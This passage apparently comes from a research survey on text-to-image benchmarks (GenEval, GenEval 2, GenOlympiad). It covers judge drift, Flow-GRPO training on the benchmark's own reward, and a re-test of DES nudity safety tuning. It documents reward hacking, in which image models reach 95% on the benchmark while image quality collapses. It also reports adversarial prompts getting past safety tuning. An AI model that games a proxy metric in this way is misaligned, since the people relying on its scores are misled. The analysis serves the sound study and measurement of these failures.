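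There is also an arithmetical reason for the gap to grow. Suppose people accept a share h of a model's images, and GenEval misjudges a fixed share e of all images, good and bad alike. Its score is then h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e, which falls short of the human score by

gap = e · (2h − 1)

Wrong failures and wrong passes cancel out if half the images are correct, but if nearly all are correct, there are few bad images to pass by mistake, so the errors lower the score. The last column of the table uses e = 0.17, the rate of disagreement in 2023, and reproduces much of the trend. A judge that had not deteriorated could therefore have understated Gemini's score by almost 15 points. However, some of that 17% was disagreement among the annotators. With the 9% error rate from the unanimous images, the formula gives a gap of 7.8 points for Gemini, which leaves more of the observed gap to be explained by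 the detector's trouble with new images.

Models that people scored about equally give better evidence of that problem. Qwen-Image and Gemini are less than a point apart in the human scores, but their gaps are 11.0 and 17.7 points. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3-medium also have similar human scores, but the gap for FLUX.1-dev is almost twice as large. Since the human scores are nearly the same within each pair, the difference in gaps must come mainly from how accurately GenEval scores each model's images.

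### What a gain of two points means

According to Kamath and colleagues, papers usually report gains of 2 to 3 points over the previous best model, which is small next to GenEval's error of up to 17.7 points. This comparison is a little unfair, because an error that affects two models equally doesn't change the gap between their scores, but the errors are often unequal. Bagel scores 3.4 points higher than Gemini on GenEval but 5.4 points lower in human judgements, a discrepancy of 8.8 points, or about three times the usual gain.

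Comparing one model before and after tuning should be safer, as long as the tuning doesn't change the style of the images. Preference tuning often does, and making the images look more or less like COCO photographs could shift the score by itself.

GenEval scores are also comparable only when the prompts are handled the same way. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium's score rose from 62.8% to 74.3% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, with no change to the model's weights. Its score on position prompts rose from 22% to 60%.

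Researchers still report GenEval scores, sometimes with a caution. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) warns that a score below 95% does not prove that the images fall short by the same amount, and it supplements GenEval with GenEval 2 and visual inspection.

### One model auditing another

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, first posted in May 2026) estimates how many of the images that GenEval fails are actually correct. The paper describes a system, also called EPIC, that turns the prompt into a list of requirements, checks each image against the list, and edits the image or generates a new one if something is missing. The system scored 90.0% on GenEval. The researchers gave the 227 images that GenEval had failed to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct.

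GPT-5.5 overturned all 19 failures on the single-object and two-object prompts, where the detector had not found an object. It overturned 32 of 36 on position, 35 of 41 on counting and 75 of 90 on two coloured objects. On single colours it overturned 29 of 41, the lowest share. The category scores imply 2,212 images in total. If GPT-5.5 was always right and GenEval passed no bad images, EPIC's failure rate was 1.7% instead of about 10%.

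A disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. GPT-5.5 may accept too many near misses, and the audit had no human answers to check it against. The audit also covered only the failures, so it could raise EPIC's score but never lower it. Mun and colleagues had some interest in the outcome, because on GenEval EPIC lost to a simpler method that generates 32 images and keeps the one another vision model scores highest (96.4%), while on GenEval 2 EPIC won easily.

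The human audit makes their estimate believable, though. With rewritten prompts, GenEval failed 17.9% of Gemini's images, while people rejected 3.3%. At least 82% of GenEval's failing verdicts were therefore wrong, which is close to GPT-5.5's figure for a different system. An audit by a second model is an inexpensive way to find suspicious verdicts, and people can then check a sample of them to learn how far to trust that audit.

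### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2. They measure a prompt's difficulty by counting its atoms, which are objects, attributes, numbers and relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The 800 prompts include 100 at each length from three to ten atoms. Half of the 40 objects are from outside COCO, the numbers go up to seven, and the verbs are "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over".

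Annotators marked images for half of the prompts, atom by atom. The atom-level score is the share of atoms that are right, and the prompt-level score is the share of images in which every atom is right. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best prompt-level score, 35.8%, and an atom-level score of 85.3%. If errors were independent, that atom-level score would give prompt-level scores of 62% on three-atom prompts, 20% on ten-atom prompts and 38% on average, so 35.8% is roughly what one would expect from prompts with so many requirements. Each atom also seems to be harder to get right in a longer prompt. Gemini, without rewriting, got 58% of three-atom prompts right but only 4% of ten-atom prompts.

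The automatic judge for GenEval 2 is called Soft-TIFA. It puts one question per atom to Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and records the probability p that the model gives to the right answer. For a prompt with N atoms there are two ways to combine them:

AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates atom-level accuracy, and the geometric mean (GM) is meant to estimate prompt-level accuracy. Kamath and colleagues illustrate both with an image that FLUX.1-dev made for the bicycle prompt. Qwen3-VL gave a probability of 0.99 to each of five expected answers: there are bicycles, they are white, there are cows, they are plastic, and the bicycles are in front. It gave less than one in ten million to each of the expected counts, four bicycles and three cows. The AM is 0.71, which matches five of the seven atoms being right, and the GM is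 0.01, which fits an image that gets the prompt as a whole wrong.

The GM is more lenient when the model is less certain. If a ten-atom image gets 0.99 on nine atoms and 0.1 on the tenth, and the answers are independent, the probability that everything is right is about 9%, but the GM is 0.79 because it takes the tenth root. This helps explain why the average GM was higher than the human prompt-level score for all eight models. Gemini, for example, had a GM of 44.6 and a human score of 31.0, and Qwen-Image had 33.8 and 26.8. A GM of 70 therefore doesn't mean 70% of the images are fully correct.

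Kamath and colleagues validated Soft-TIFA using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. Soft-TIFA's GM reached 94.5%, compared with 91.6% for the original TIFA method and 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses Qwen3-VL's answer to a single question about the whole prompt.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even if every score is inflated. Prompt length also makes part of the task easy. The human results at each length imply that ranking Gemini's images by the number of atoms in the prompt, fewest first, gives an AUROC of about 75% without using the images.

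### The best scores in 2026

Since GenEval 2 appeared, the largest gains have come from systems that generate an image, check it and try again. *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a vision-language model checks each requirement and another step rewrites the prompt, for up to five rounds. The table compares some GM scores.

| Image model | One image per prompt | With repeated checking |
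|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | – |
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | – |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 | 71.5 (EPIC) |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 29.0 | 70.4 (GEMS) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 31.0 | 63.5 (GEMS) |

The underlying image models are unchanged, so the higher scores apply only to a service that runs the whole loop. EPIC called its image generator or editor 13.6 times per prompt on average and took about 176 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for a single image. Much of its gain came from counting, where accuracy per atom rose from 58% to 85%, while accuracy on verbs rose only from 38% to 42%.

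It is also unclear how much of the gain a user would notice. Mun and colleagues ran a blind comparison with 25 volunteers on DrawBench, a separate set of 200 prompts. The volunteers judged that EPIC matched the prompt better than ordinary generation in 54.1% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. ImageReward fell from 1.21 to 1.04. These results don't contradict the GenEval 2 result, because DrawBench has less of the counting that EPIC is good at fixing, but they show that doubling a score on one mix of prompts may bring little improvement on another.

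### GenOlympiad and the present frontier

In October 2026, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) introduced a test of 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible for current models. The prompts include requests for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and for 23 dice that add up to 131. Its strict score is the percentage of images that satisfy every requirement.

| System | Strict score |
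|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open weights) | 3.5 |

The prompts were selected for difficulty, so these results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They do show that the near-perfect scores from human raters on GenEval came from easy prompts. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that produced its pictures as web pages, did well, and rewriting the prompts also helped, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what to draw. For example, drawing 23 dice that add up to 131 requires first choosing numbers with that total.

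The ranking sometimes differs from human opinion. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated GPT-Image-2 slightly above Nano Banana Pro for how well its images matched the prompt, 8.96 to 8.65 out of 10. But on GenOlympiad, Nano Banana Pro's strict score is more than twice GPT-Image-2's. The two tests use different prompts, and a rating out of ten gives partial credit to an image that is nearly right.

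For a counting task, GenOlympiad's judge draws a box around each object, has a vision-language model check the boxes, and uses an ordinary program to count them. If the boxes still fail the check after several attempts, the task does not count towards the image model's score. This happens more often with weaker image models, which may inflate their scores if the excluded images are also the bad ones.

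### Will Soft-TIFA drift less?

Kamath and colleagues argue that a judge that checks one atom at a time should work better on new kinds of images than one that checks the whole prompt at once. They tested this by running both methods with vision-language models of different ages. The table gives the AUROC over all eight image models, in per cent.

| Vision-language model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (GM) |
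|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 91.2 | 90.6 |

VQAScore loses 5.4 points and Soft-TIFA only 1.5 when Qwen3-VL is replaced with Qwen2-VL, which is 13 months older. VQAScore also did worse on image models released after the vision-language model, while Soft-TIFA declined less. This supports the argument, but only over a short period and for one family of judges. With GPT-4o the order is reversed, although Kamath and colleagues note that it is unclear what that closed model's probabilities represent. The results for the oldest image models are also noisy, since only ten of Stable Diffusion 2.1's 400 images were fully correct.

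Soft-TIFA's GM exceeds the human score by 2.7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 13.6 for Gemini. This growing gap need not be drift, because stronger models produce more images with a single mistake, which the GM penalises only lightly. At the atom level, the error instead shrinks, from 7.1 points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 1.6 points too low for Gemini.

Asking about one atom at a time helps only if the vision-language model can answer the question. On verbs, Soft-TIFA gave the four strongest models an average of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. In GenOlympiad, a harder test, 117 questions needed evidence from the image, such as counts of many objects. On these, a vision-language model agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when asked directly, but 91.5% of the time when boxes and guide lines were drawn on the image. As prompts include larger numbers and more complicated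 relations, single questions may become too hard for the judge even if the look of the images stops changing.

Kamath and colleagues accept that a larger change in the images could make Soft-TIFA drift as VQAScore did. Developers can also bring the judge's mistakes into their own systems. EPIC, for example, uses a larger version of Qwen3-VL than Soft-TIFA does for some of its checks. If both versions miss the same flaw in an image, EPIC could accept the image and Soft-TIFA could then give it a high score.

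## Flow-GRPO: training a model on its own benchmark

In May 2025 Liu and colleagues published Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium, an open image generator, from 63% to 95%. The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, and the reward came from its detector. Unlike most models on a leaderboard, which were trained for something broader, this one was trained specifically to score well on the benchmark, so it can show what a high score means after such training.

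### How Flow-GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) was first used on language models. The model produces several answers to one question, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

To apply this to images, Flow-GRPO treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the model takes in the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its decision is the slightly cleaner image it produces. The detector checks only the finished image, and the resulting reward counts equally for every step.

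The usual flow-matching sampler leaves nothing to decide, because each noisy image has exactly one successor. Flow-GRPO therefore adds randomness to each step:

x_next = x + [ v + (σ²/2t) · (x + (1 − t)·v) ] · Δt + σ · √|Δt| · ε

- x is the current noisy image and v the velocity that the network predicts for it.
- t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), so Δt, the size of the step, is negative.
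- ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ sets how much of it enters.

With σ = 0 this is the ordinary sampler. The second term in the brackets compensates for the added noise, so that in theory the images at each noise level have the same distribution as before. With noise added, each step is a draw from a bell curve, and the probability of that draw is easy to compute and adjust. Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed the learning and too much ruined the images. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images are blurry, but training only requires ranking them.

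The model makes 24 images for each prompt, and each image receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward R is above or below the group's average:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes, and the images in a group of only four contain four, four, three and one giraffes. The counting reward is 1 minus the error as a share of the requested number, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.31, which gives advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training makes the steps behind the first two images more probable and the steps behind the last one less probable. The image with three giraffes is wrong but has no effect, because its reward equals the group mean.

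Clipping and a KL penalty keep the model from changing too fast or too far. Clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability by more than a tiny fraction in one update. The KL penalty compares the tuned model with the frozen base model. Both now take bell-curve steps of the same width, so the penalty at each step is proportional to ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², the squared difference between the velocities the two models predict for the same noisy image.

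### What the 95% covers

Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's official scripts and removed any that appeared in the test, even with the objects in a different order. They used more prompts of the kinds the base model handled poorly, with seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every prompt about a single colour.

In a separate run, Flow-GRPO trained the model on 60 of the object classes and tested it on the other 20. The table shows the results of both tests.

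| Category | GenEval test, before | After | Unseen objects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colour | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

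Most of what the model learned about counting and position carried over to objects it had never trained on, so it didn't just memorise prompts. The gains were smaller further from the training data. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for flat spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for counting from 0.593 to 0.675. The score for textures, which GenEval doesn't test, fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

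*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that the untuned model needs 31 attempts at a GenEval prompt to match the tuned model's success rate on a single attempt. On spatial relations, even 128 attempts are not enough. After tuning, the success rate fell by more than 0.1 on only one of the benchmark's 553 prompts.

These results come from short prompts that list a few objects, so they are weak evidence about portraits, street scenes or long descriptions, and no evidence about harmful content.

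The rise to 95% also may not come entirely from more correct images. The 2025 audit showed that GenEval fails many pictures that people accept, so a model can score 95% only if its images are both correct and recognisable to the detector. Flow-GRPO rewards both equally. Some of the base model's "failures" were probably correct pictures that the detector misread, and the tuned model may have learned to draw the same things more recognisably. Only human judgments of both models' images could separate the two effects.

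### The same score with and without the penalty

The most informative result in the paper is from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. Liu and colleagues trained the model on GenEval with and without the KL penalty, then measured image quality on DrawBench, the set of 200 general prompts. One of the metrics, DeQA, is a vision-language model that grades low-level quality such as distortion and damaged textures. Another, UnifiedReward, is a more recent preference score.

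| | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Tuned without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Tuned with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |

The two tuned models score equally well on GenEval, so their GenEval scores alone don't show that training without the penalty damaged the model. Without the penalty, all five other scores fell below the base model's, with DeQA down by 1.30. With the penalty, DeQA and the aesthetic score fell slightly and the other three rose.

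This is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of a proxy gap, the difference between what developers want and what the reward measures. GenEval's reward covers objects, numbers, colours and positions. A sharp image of four giraffes and a smeared one get the same score if the detector finds all four, so training doesn't favour the sharp one.

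The KL penalty helps because, at the optimum of the alignment objective, two images that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the base model. If the base model rarely produced smeared giraffes, the ideal tuned model rarely would either. Without the penalty, the objective treats all images with full marks as equally good. The penalty protects less well when the damaged image scores slightly higher than the good one, for example because a plain background makes the objects easier to detect.

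The pattern was similar when Liu and colleagues trained the model to write text on signs. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92% with the penalty and 93% without it, but DeQA was 4.06 with it and 3.66 without. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, none of the quality scores fell, but the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly the same picture. Scores that grade one image at a time cannot detect this, since each picture may be good by itself.

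### What human judges found

All the evaluators in that ablation are automatic, and few human studies have covered models tuned this way. *GDRO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, had people compare images from the original FLUX.1, several Flow-GRPO versions of it and its own method. The researchers concluded that Flow-GRPO had worsened both image quality and the match to the prompt. They also show images that get full marks on GenEval but have lost most of their detail, and images that get full marks for text rendering but have huge letters crowding out the rest of the scene. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, and FLUX.1 is a different base model, so this doesn't overturn the good results that Liu and colleagues reported with the penalty. But it shows that stable automatic scores don't rule out a loss that people would notice.

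A much larger human study tested a remedy called DDRL, which keeps the tuned model close to real training images instead of to the base model's output. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DDRL's developers used 10,000 human evaluations and more than a million GPU hours of training, and that the results supported this approach as a protection against reward hacking.

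### Flaws that most scores miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared how different rewards affect a model. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Because Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, their results are better evidence about the rewards than about how a diffusion model responds to them.

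Training on HPS produced garish, oversaturated colours, while training on an object detector produced simple scenes with the objects in the centre. Malformed objects remained with every reward tested, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the scores could detect such flaws. Each pair had one clean image and one with visible artifacts. A good score should be higher for the clean one.

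| Score | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Random guessing would give about 101 correct choices, with a standard error of seven, so neither HPS nor DeQA did measurably better than chance. In the Flow-GRPO ablation, DeQA can detect the blur and noise in images from the run without the penalty, but its score of 4.01 for the run with the penalty is therefore poor evidence that the objects are well formed. The rise in ImageReward in that run is somewhat better evidence.

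Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artifacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images, so ArtifactReward may lead the table partly because the wording was tuned to that kind of image.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made images from both sizes of Janus-Pro more realistic, as graded by GPT-4o. For the larger model, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. For the smaller model, HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and adding ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.576. These are large gains, but GPT-4o was grading images from a model that another vision-language model had helped to train, and the two may miss some of the same flaws.

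### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

The KL penalty slows training because it also discourages images that deserve their high reward. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to apply the penalty only where the reward looks wrong. Several of them had worked on Flow-GRPO, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults.

GARDO ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30%, on average, on the other two, the 65-point difference makes it suspicious. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total. It also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others in their group. At least every 100 training steps, it replaces the frozen reference model with the current model so that the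 penalty doesn't hold the model back as it improves.

The table compares four versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium. Each tuned version was trained on GenEval for 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is a newer version of HPS, and diversity measures how much images generated from the same prompt differ.

| | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
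| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty* | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

*This run also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. That division turns tiny, meaningless reward differences into full-sized advantages when all the images in a group score about the same. Leaving it out without adding a penalty raised HPSv3 only slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91.

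GARDO matches the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoids most of the damage, but its HPSv3 and PickScore are still slightly below the base model's, so it reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. The diversity figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is measured with DINOv3, the same network GARDO used in training to determine which images were different. The scores from ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, which the table omits, are not fully held out either, since GARDO used both to help choose which images to penalise.

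Replacing the reference model makes verification harder. With a fixed reference, a small KL divergence shows that the tuned model is still close to the base model. When the reference is replaced at least 20 or so times in 2,000 steps, each stage may move the model only slightly, but its total distance from the base model has no limit. In a text-rendering run, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between steps 600 and 1,400, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60.

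### Smoothing the reward

Another remedy changes how training uses the reward. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. A reward model may have similar weak spots, where a barely visible change raises the score. They measure the sharpness of the reward at an image x as

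S = r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than a set size

When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2, sharper rewards correlated with lower PickScores (−0.80) and lower ImageReward scores (−0.67). Their method therefore shifts the image's pixels and the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It then trains on the reward of the worsened image, so an image scores well only if similar images do too.

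AlignProp, an existing training method, raised the HPS score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of reward hacking. With the smoothing added, HPS rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. The benefit was much smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where PickScore stayed within 0.01 of the base model's 22.40 on the same type of test. A human comparison with 17 people supported the method, but Kim and Sim say the comparison was too small to be conclusive.

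They tested only training methods that follow the reward model's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the score. Flow-GRPO uses only the final score. Smoothing has therefore not yet been shown to help a model trained on GenEval, where the reward depends on the detector's count.

### Are penalties and mixed rewards enough?

A developer could reply that reward hacking is an engineering problem already solved by using a KL penalty and adding some quality scores to the reward, and there is decent evidence for this. Liu and colleagues' penalised model reached the same 0.95 as the unpenalised one and kept nearly all of its measured quality, though it took longer to train. Even without a penalty, the damage isn't inevitable. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports training a discrete flow model, a relative of flow matching that works with discrete tokens, to 0.93 on GenEval without a KL penalty. On DrawBench,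 the aesthetic score slipped, but the five other scores rose.

Still, setting the strength of the penalty doesn't guarantee a particular level of quality. He et al. also tested DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, its GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89. HPSv3 and ImageReward were still above the base model's scores, but diversity was 13.7, compared with 21.8 before tuning. Developers have to choose when to stop training, and they can choose well only if they use a measure that detects the damage.

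When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, training was steadier, but the oversaturated colours and malformed objects remained. Neither score reliably penalises malformed objects, so combining the scores couldn't eliminate them. Mixing rewards can also slow progress on the main task, as He and colleagues found when they added ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor to a text-rendering reward.

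A score added to the reward mixture also stops being a held-out metric. Penalties and mixed rewards are worth using, but showing that they worked requires evidence that wasn't used in training, preferably from people who look at the images.

### Flow-DPPO: the same experiment on GenEval 2

*PromptRL* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 on GenEval, which leaves little room for improvement. Developers have since begun training on its successor, GenEval 2. In June 2026, six months after GenEval 2 appeared, *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 training prompts from the benchmark's templates and tested on its 800 official prompts.

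Flow-DPPO limits updates using the KL divergence between the old and new models. Flow-GRPO's clipping instead uses the change in probability of one randomly drawn step, which is a noisy measure of how much the model has changed. Because each step is drawn from a normal distribution, the divergence has an exact formula, ‖μ_old − μ_new‖² / 2σ², where μ is the distribution's mean and σ its standard deviation. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if this divergence is already above a threshold and the update would move the model further from the old one.

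Ping and colleagues tracked CLIP, PickScore and HPS v2 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, which was not used in training. With every method, these held-out scores rose at first, then fell as training continued, even as the GenEval 2 score kept rising. They fell less with Flow-DPPO. The table shows the final scores for FLUX.2-Klein-base-9B when GenEval 2 was the only reward. GRPO-Guard is an earlier attempt to correct the clipping, and CPS is a different way of adding noise.

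| | GenEval 2 | CLIP | PickScore | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.4 | 0.254 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 0.264 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 0.230 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 0.278 | 21.27 | 0.285 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 92.6 | 0.265 | 20.79 | 0.272 |

GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO are 2.3 points apart on GenEval 2, but one finished well below the base model on all three held-out scores and the other finished above it. The version with the best GenEval 2 score, 92.6, did worse than plain Flow-DPPO on all three. Its GenEval 2 score is more than twice Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 44.6, but the model was trained on that measure, and these figures include no human check of how many images are fully correct.

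In a second set of runs, Ping and colleagues added the three other scores to the reward. All three rose well above the base model's, but Flow-DPPO's GenEval 2 score was 57.7, compared with 85.1 in the first set. This supports mixing rewards to balance goals, though none of the four scores was held out from training. A moderate KL penalty raised the final GenEval 2 score here, so the penalty doesn't always reduce performance.

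The base model is also a weak baseline in these comparisons. The main FLUX.2 runs did not use guidance, which normally improves an untuned model's images. Ping and colleagues give the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium a PickScore of 19.99 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while Liu and colleagues had measured 21.72 for the same model on prompts from that collection. After training on GenEval 2 alone, the best version of the model reached 20.50, which is above Ping and colleagues' baseline but below the score Liu and colleagues had measured for the untuned model a year earlier. The prompts and settings may differ, so the two papers' scores are not strictly comparable.

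## Safety tuning that appeared to cost nothing

Safety tuning should stop a model from making harmful images without making it worse at harmless ones. In 2025, a method called DES seemed to do both on Stable Diffusion. The evidence that it hadn't made harmless images worse was FID and CLIPScore. A more detailed test in 2026 found that the tuned model had become noticeably worse at following ordinary prompts.

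### How text-encoder tuning works

DES and several related methods retrain the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. The denoiser receives the prompt only as an embedding, so if a request for nudity gets an embedding like that of a harmless sentence, the denoiser generates a harmless image. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds two practical reasons for retraining the encoder. It is smaller than the denoiser, so it trains faster, and once tuned it can be plugged into related models.

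It is hard to change how a model responds to unsafe prompts without also changing how it responds to others. When Zhang and colleagues applied an older erasure method to the text encoder, adversarial prompts (text optimised to get round the tuning) succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but FID rose from 16.7 to 59.1. Their own method, AdvUnlearn, searches during training for prompts that make the model produce nudity again and trains against them. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions on 243 harmless prompts. With AdvUnlearn, FID was 19.3, but attacks succeeded 21% of the time.

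DES stands for Distorting Embedding Space. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It trains on 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, s*, and subtracts a multiple of n, the embedding of "nudity", to get a target:

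t = s* − α · n/‖n‖

The training loss is then

L = λ · L_safe + (1 − λ) · (L_unsafe + L_nudity)

- L_unsafe = 1 − cos(ũ, t) moves the unsafe prompt's new embedding ũ towards the target.
- L_safe consists mainly of 1 − cos(s̃, s), which keeps a safe prompt's new embedding s̃ close to its old one, s. A second term relaxes this for safe prompts that resemble "nudity".
- L_nudity moves the word "nudity" towards the embedding of an empty prompt.
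- λ sets the balance, and Ahn and Jung chose 0.3.

The target is unrelated to the user's request. One pair matches an unsafe sentence about a sumo wrestler in a doorway with a safe one about lace on a collar.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DES cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 78.0% to 0.5%, as judged by a nudity detector. FID improved from 16.57 to 15.44, while CLIPScore (100 times the cosine similarity) fell from 26.46 to 25.52. Ahn and Jung concluded that harmless images were about as good as before.

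The appendix, which also appears in the preprint *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (2025), contained some warning signs. ImageReward, the learned preference score, fell from 0.155 to −0.032. CLIPScore fell from 28.9 to 24.3 on a prompt about a school bus and a car waiting at a railway crossing, and from 30.3 to 22.1 on one about a shirtless man making lunch.

### The 2026 re-test

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested DES and other methods with TIFA, the question-answering score. They generated one image for each of TIFA's 4,081 prompts and had a Qwen vision-language model answer the questions. The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE and RECE edit the denoiser's weights, SLD steers the model during generation, and SAGE is the paper's own method. Lower is better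 in the first two columns.

| | Attack success, % | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | TIFA, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.6 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| DES | 1.0 | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| MACE | 7.4 | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| RECE | 18.1 | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| SLD | 59.8 | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 |

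DES scored 4.7 points lower than the base model on TIFA, a 6.2% drop. With about six questions per prompt, that is roughly one more wrong answer for every three or four images. The loss on food was 13.0 points, compared with 1.2 on spatial relations.

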